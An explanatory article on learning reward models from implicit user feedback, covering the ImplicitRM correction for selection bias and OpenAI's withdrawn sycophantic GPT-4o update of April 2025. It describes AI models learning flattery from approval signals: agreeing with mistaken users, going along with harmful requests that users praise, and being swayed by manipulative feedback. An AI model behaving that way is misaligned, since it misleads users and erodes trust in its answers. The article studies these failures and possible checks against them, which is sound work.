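Users are more likely to react to some replies than to others, even when the replies are equally good or bad. This is called selection bias. If a bot were trained on complaints, for example, its training data would contain many repetitive replies but few plausible false statements, which users often miss.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a correction called ImplicitRM. It trains a reward model, which is software that scores replies to guide a chatbot's training. They use actions such as copying a reply, not what users say. Users copy a reply only if they like it and are inclined to act, so an uncopied reply may be a bad one or a good one that the user only wanted to read.

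Suppose users like 60% of a bot's factual answers and 60% of its small talk. They copy half of the factual answers they like, to keep the information, but only 5% of the small talk they like.

| | Factual questions | Small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that users like | 60% | 60% |
| Liked replies that users copy | 50% | 5% |
| All replies that users copy | 30% | 3% |
| Uncopied replies that users like | 43% | 59% |

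A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as bad would score factual replies ten times as high as small talk. ImplicitRM instead estimates the chance that the user liked an uncopied reply. If *p* is the chance that a user likes the reply and *t* is the chance that the user acts on liking it, that estimate is

*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *p* × *t*)

The last row of the table comes from this formula. ImplicitRM counts an uncopied factual reply as 43% good and uncopied small talk as 59% good. Copied replies count as 100% good, and including them brings the average to 60% for both factual replies and small talk.

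Nobody observes *p* or *t*. A copying rate of 30% could mean that users like 60% of replies and copy half of those, or that they like 30% and copy all of them. ImplicitRM learns both values from the same data by alternating between estimating them and updating the reward model. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the correction removes the bias if the estimated chances are right, but copying rates alone can't show whether they are. A developer could check by asking a random sample of users what they thought of replies they hadn't copied.

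The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three collections of rated replies by hiding the ratings and simulating users who acted on only some of the replies they liked. They measured accuracy with *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Treating silence as dislike gave an *R*² of 0.12 on the hardest collection and 0.55 on the easiest. ImplicitRM raised these to 0.31 and 0.79, but the best existing methods had already achieved most of that improvement, reaching 0.28 and 0.75.

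These tests involved no real users, and applying the method to complaints would take further work. The observed action would then indicate a bad reply instead of a good one, and it would also depend on the user being willing to object. ImplicitRM assumes that an observed action always means the same thing, but See and Manning found that users sometimes complain about good replies.

### Does user approval reward flattery?

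In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later *expanding on sycophancy* adds that the update had introduced a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

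Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the updated model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI. The company released it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Those tests also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please users.

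This case doesn't show what training on users' next messages would do, because it involved explicit feedback and OpenAI had changed several other things at once, including how the model used memory. But training on those messages can also reward agreement. In Huang's study, real users objected more often to replies that correctly disagreed with them than to replies that wrongly agreed. A model trained only to avoid objections would learn to agree with mistaken users rather than correct them. Training on praise has a similar problem, since some users praise a model for going along with harmful requests.

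Pang and colleagues didn't measure whether rewarding joyful answers leads to flattery. The closest measure they report is insincerity, which rose from 20% to 22.5% of replies. That is five more replies in 200, too few to mean much.

The content of users' comments may be a safer training signal than their satisfaction. A thumbs-down on a history answer could mean that a date was wrong or that the user disliked the conclusion. A correction such as "The battle was in 1815, not 1813" contains a claim that software can check before the model learns from it. Li and colleagues' sorting step could also discard demands unrelated to answering the question well.

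Specific feedback can still teach flattery. If a user writes "stop contradicting me", self-distillation will probably make the model less likely to repeat its disagreement, whether or not it was correct. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, their method trains the model to give the user whatever that user values, so the model learns to agree with a user who values agreement.

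In one experiment, a chatbot quickly adapted to a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. The judge was the same language model that played the user, so a real person might notice less of a change.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's response, to guide how the model interprets the feedback. A developer could test this by training with and without the principles, then counting how often each model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it.
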